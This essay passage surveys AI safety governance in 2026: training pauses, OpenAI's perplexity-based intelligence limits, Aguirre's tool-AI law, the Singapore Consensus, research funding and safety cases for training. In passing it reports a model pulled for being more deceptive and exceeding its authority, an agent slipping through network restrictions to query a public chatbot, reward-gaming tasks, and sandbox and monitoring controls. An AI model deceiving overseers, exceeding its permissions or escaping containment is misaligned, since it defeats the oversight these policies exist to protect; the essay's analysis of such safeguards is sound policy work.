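Companies can withstand short delays. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, for 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its authority. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* suggested that Anthropic could respond by holding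 back its own strongest models, because it was already ahead. These examples don't show that a company could survive a permanent restriction that removed a large part of its models' ability.

Calls for common rules grew during the autumn. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) said OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called that month for developers to coordinate the pace of progress, and in November he proposed legislation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

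OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, went further and proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become. It argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The company's 2023 plan relied on supervision and set no such limit. But OpenAI wants the limits to rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. To pass the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor their models, so better supervision would allow more capable systems.

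OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N correct tokens in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the correct token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it 50% has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity therefore means a better model, and developers can calculate it without deciding which tasks count as intelligent.

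Perplexity alone is a poor basis for a legal limit. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could keep a model at the permitted perplexity and make it far more capable by letting it reason for longer or use tools. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI says that developers should also use other evaluations, but doesn't say how anyone would enforce the limits.

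### Making tool-like AI a legal requirement

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to enforce a stricter limit. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that developers shouldn't build systems that combine high intelligence, broad ability and high autonomy. They could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He proposes legal limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and stricter liability for systems that come closer to combining all three.

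A law of this kind would deal with the competitive problem, because nobody could sell an autonomous doctor that took customers from a company's medical predictor. Governments could also enforce limits on computing power more easily than limits on ideas, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of specialised chips.

The chief difficulty is that a law about models may miss the scaffolds that turn them into agents. Regulators would have to supervise how customers use models as well as how companies train them, and a private user's scaffold is much harder to detect than a data centre. A limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time if developers learn to train equally capable models with less.

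Countries that didn't sign up to a ban could continue building agents. ARIA gave up part of its original plan for gatekeepers because it no longer believed that dangerous AI would stay out of public hands, and public access to such AI would undermine a ban too. A ban would also mean losing some benefits of AI. For example, defending against automated cyberattacks may require intelligence, breadth and autonomy at once, and attackers might still have systems with all three despite the ban.

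These objections are strongest against a permanent, worldwide ban that depends on perfect compliance. A law that only slowed the largest developers would still give researchers more time to improve supervision. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how quickly other developers could catch up and whether researchers used the time well.

### Where the money and effort go

The *Singapore Consensus* doesn't choose between restriction and supervision. It divides technical research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them after release, and recommends using all three so that one can catch problems another misses. It also identifies work that competitors have reasons to share, such as ways of measuring risk, and compares this to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Better measurement could also make restrictions less limiting, because developers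 who know a risk precisely can use a smaller safety margin.

The consensus lists priorities but has no budget. The Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, has £27 million, while ARIA's programme on mathematically checked AI has £59 million. These sums exclude safety research inside AI companies, whose plans can be unreliable. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, did not receive most of the computing power it was promised.

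Anthropic's August study suggests that outside money might do the most good by funding the work that automated searches for training methods depend on, particularly designing tests for failures that don't have any yet. If an agent can do the searching for $4 an hour, human researchers are more valuable for this other work. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict new failures from what happened with earlier models, and building tools that turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test.

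OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally these would be safety cases, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI describes such rigour as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings new and complex behaviour.

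OpenAI's training safety guidelines combine restriction and supervision. Developers would confine the model to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and have other models try to break out of it. They would remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep records that nobody can alter, and watch for dangerous actions as they happen, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The programs that grade a model wouldn't see its written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions there. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody responded to a serious alert in time, the run would stop automatically.

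A veto is valuable only if managers are willing to use it. Under the guidelines, their performance reviews would take safety into account, but they would still work for a company that loses money when training stops. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model by staff or customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from there to the public. It also said these requirements were slowing its releases.

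Most of the evidence in such a safety case would come from tests and human judgement, but formal proof could support parts of it. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in which an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to question a public chatbot. Engineers can precisely specify a requirement such as "No message leaves this network" and try to prove that the software enforces it, whatever the model inside is like.
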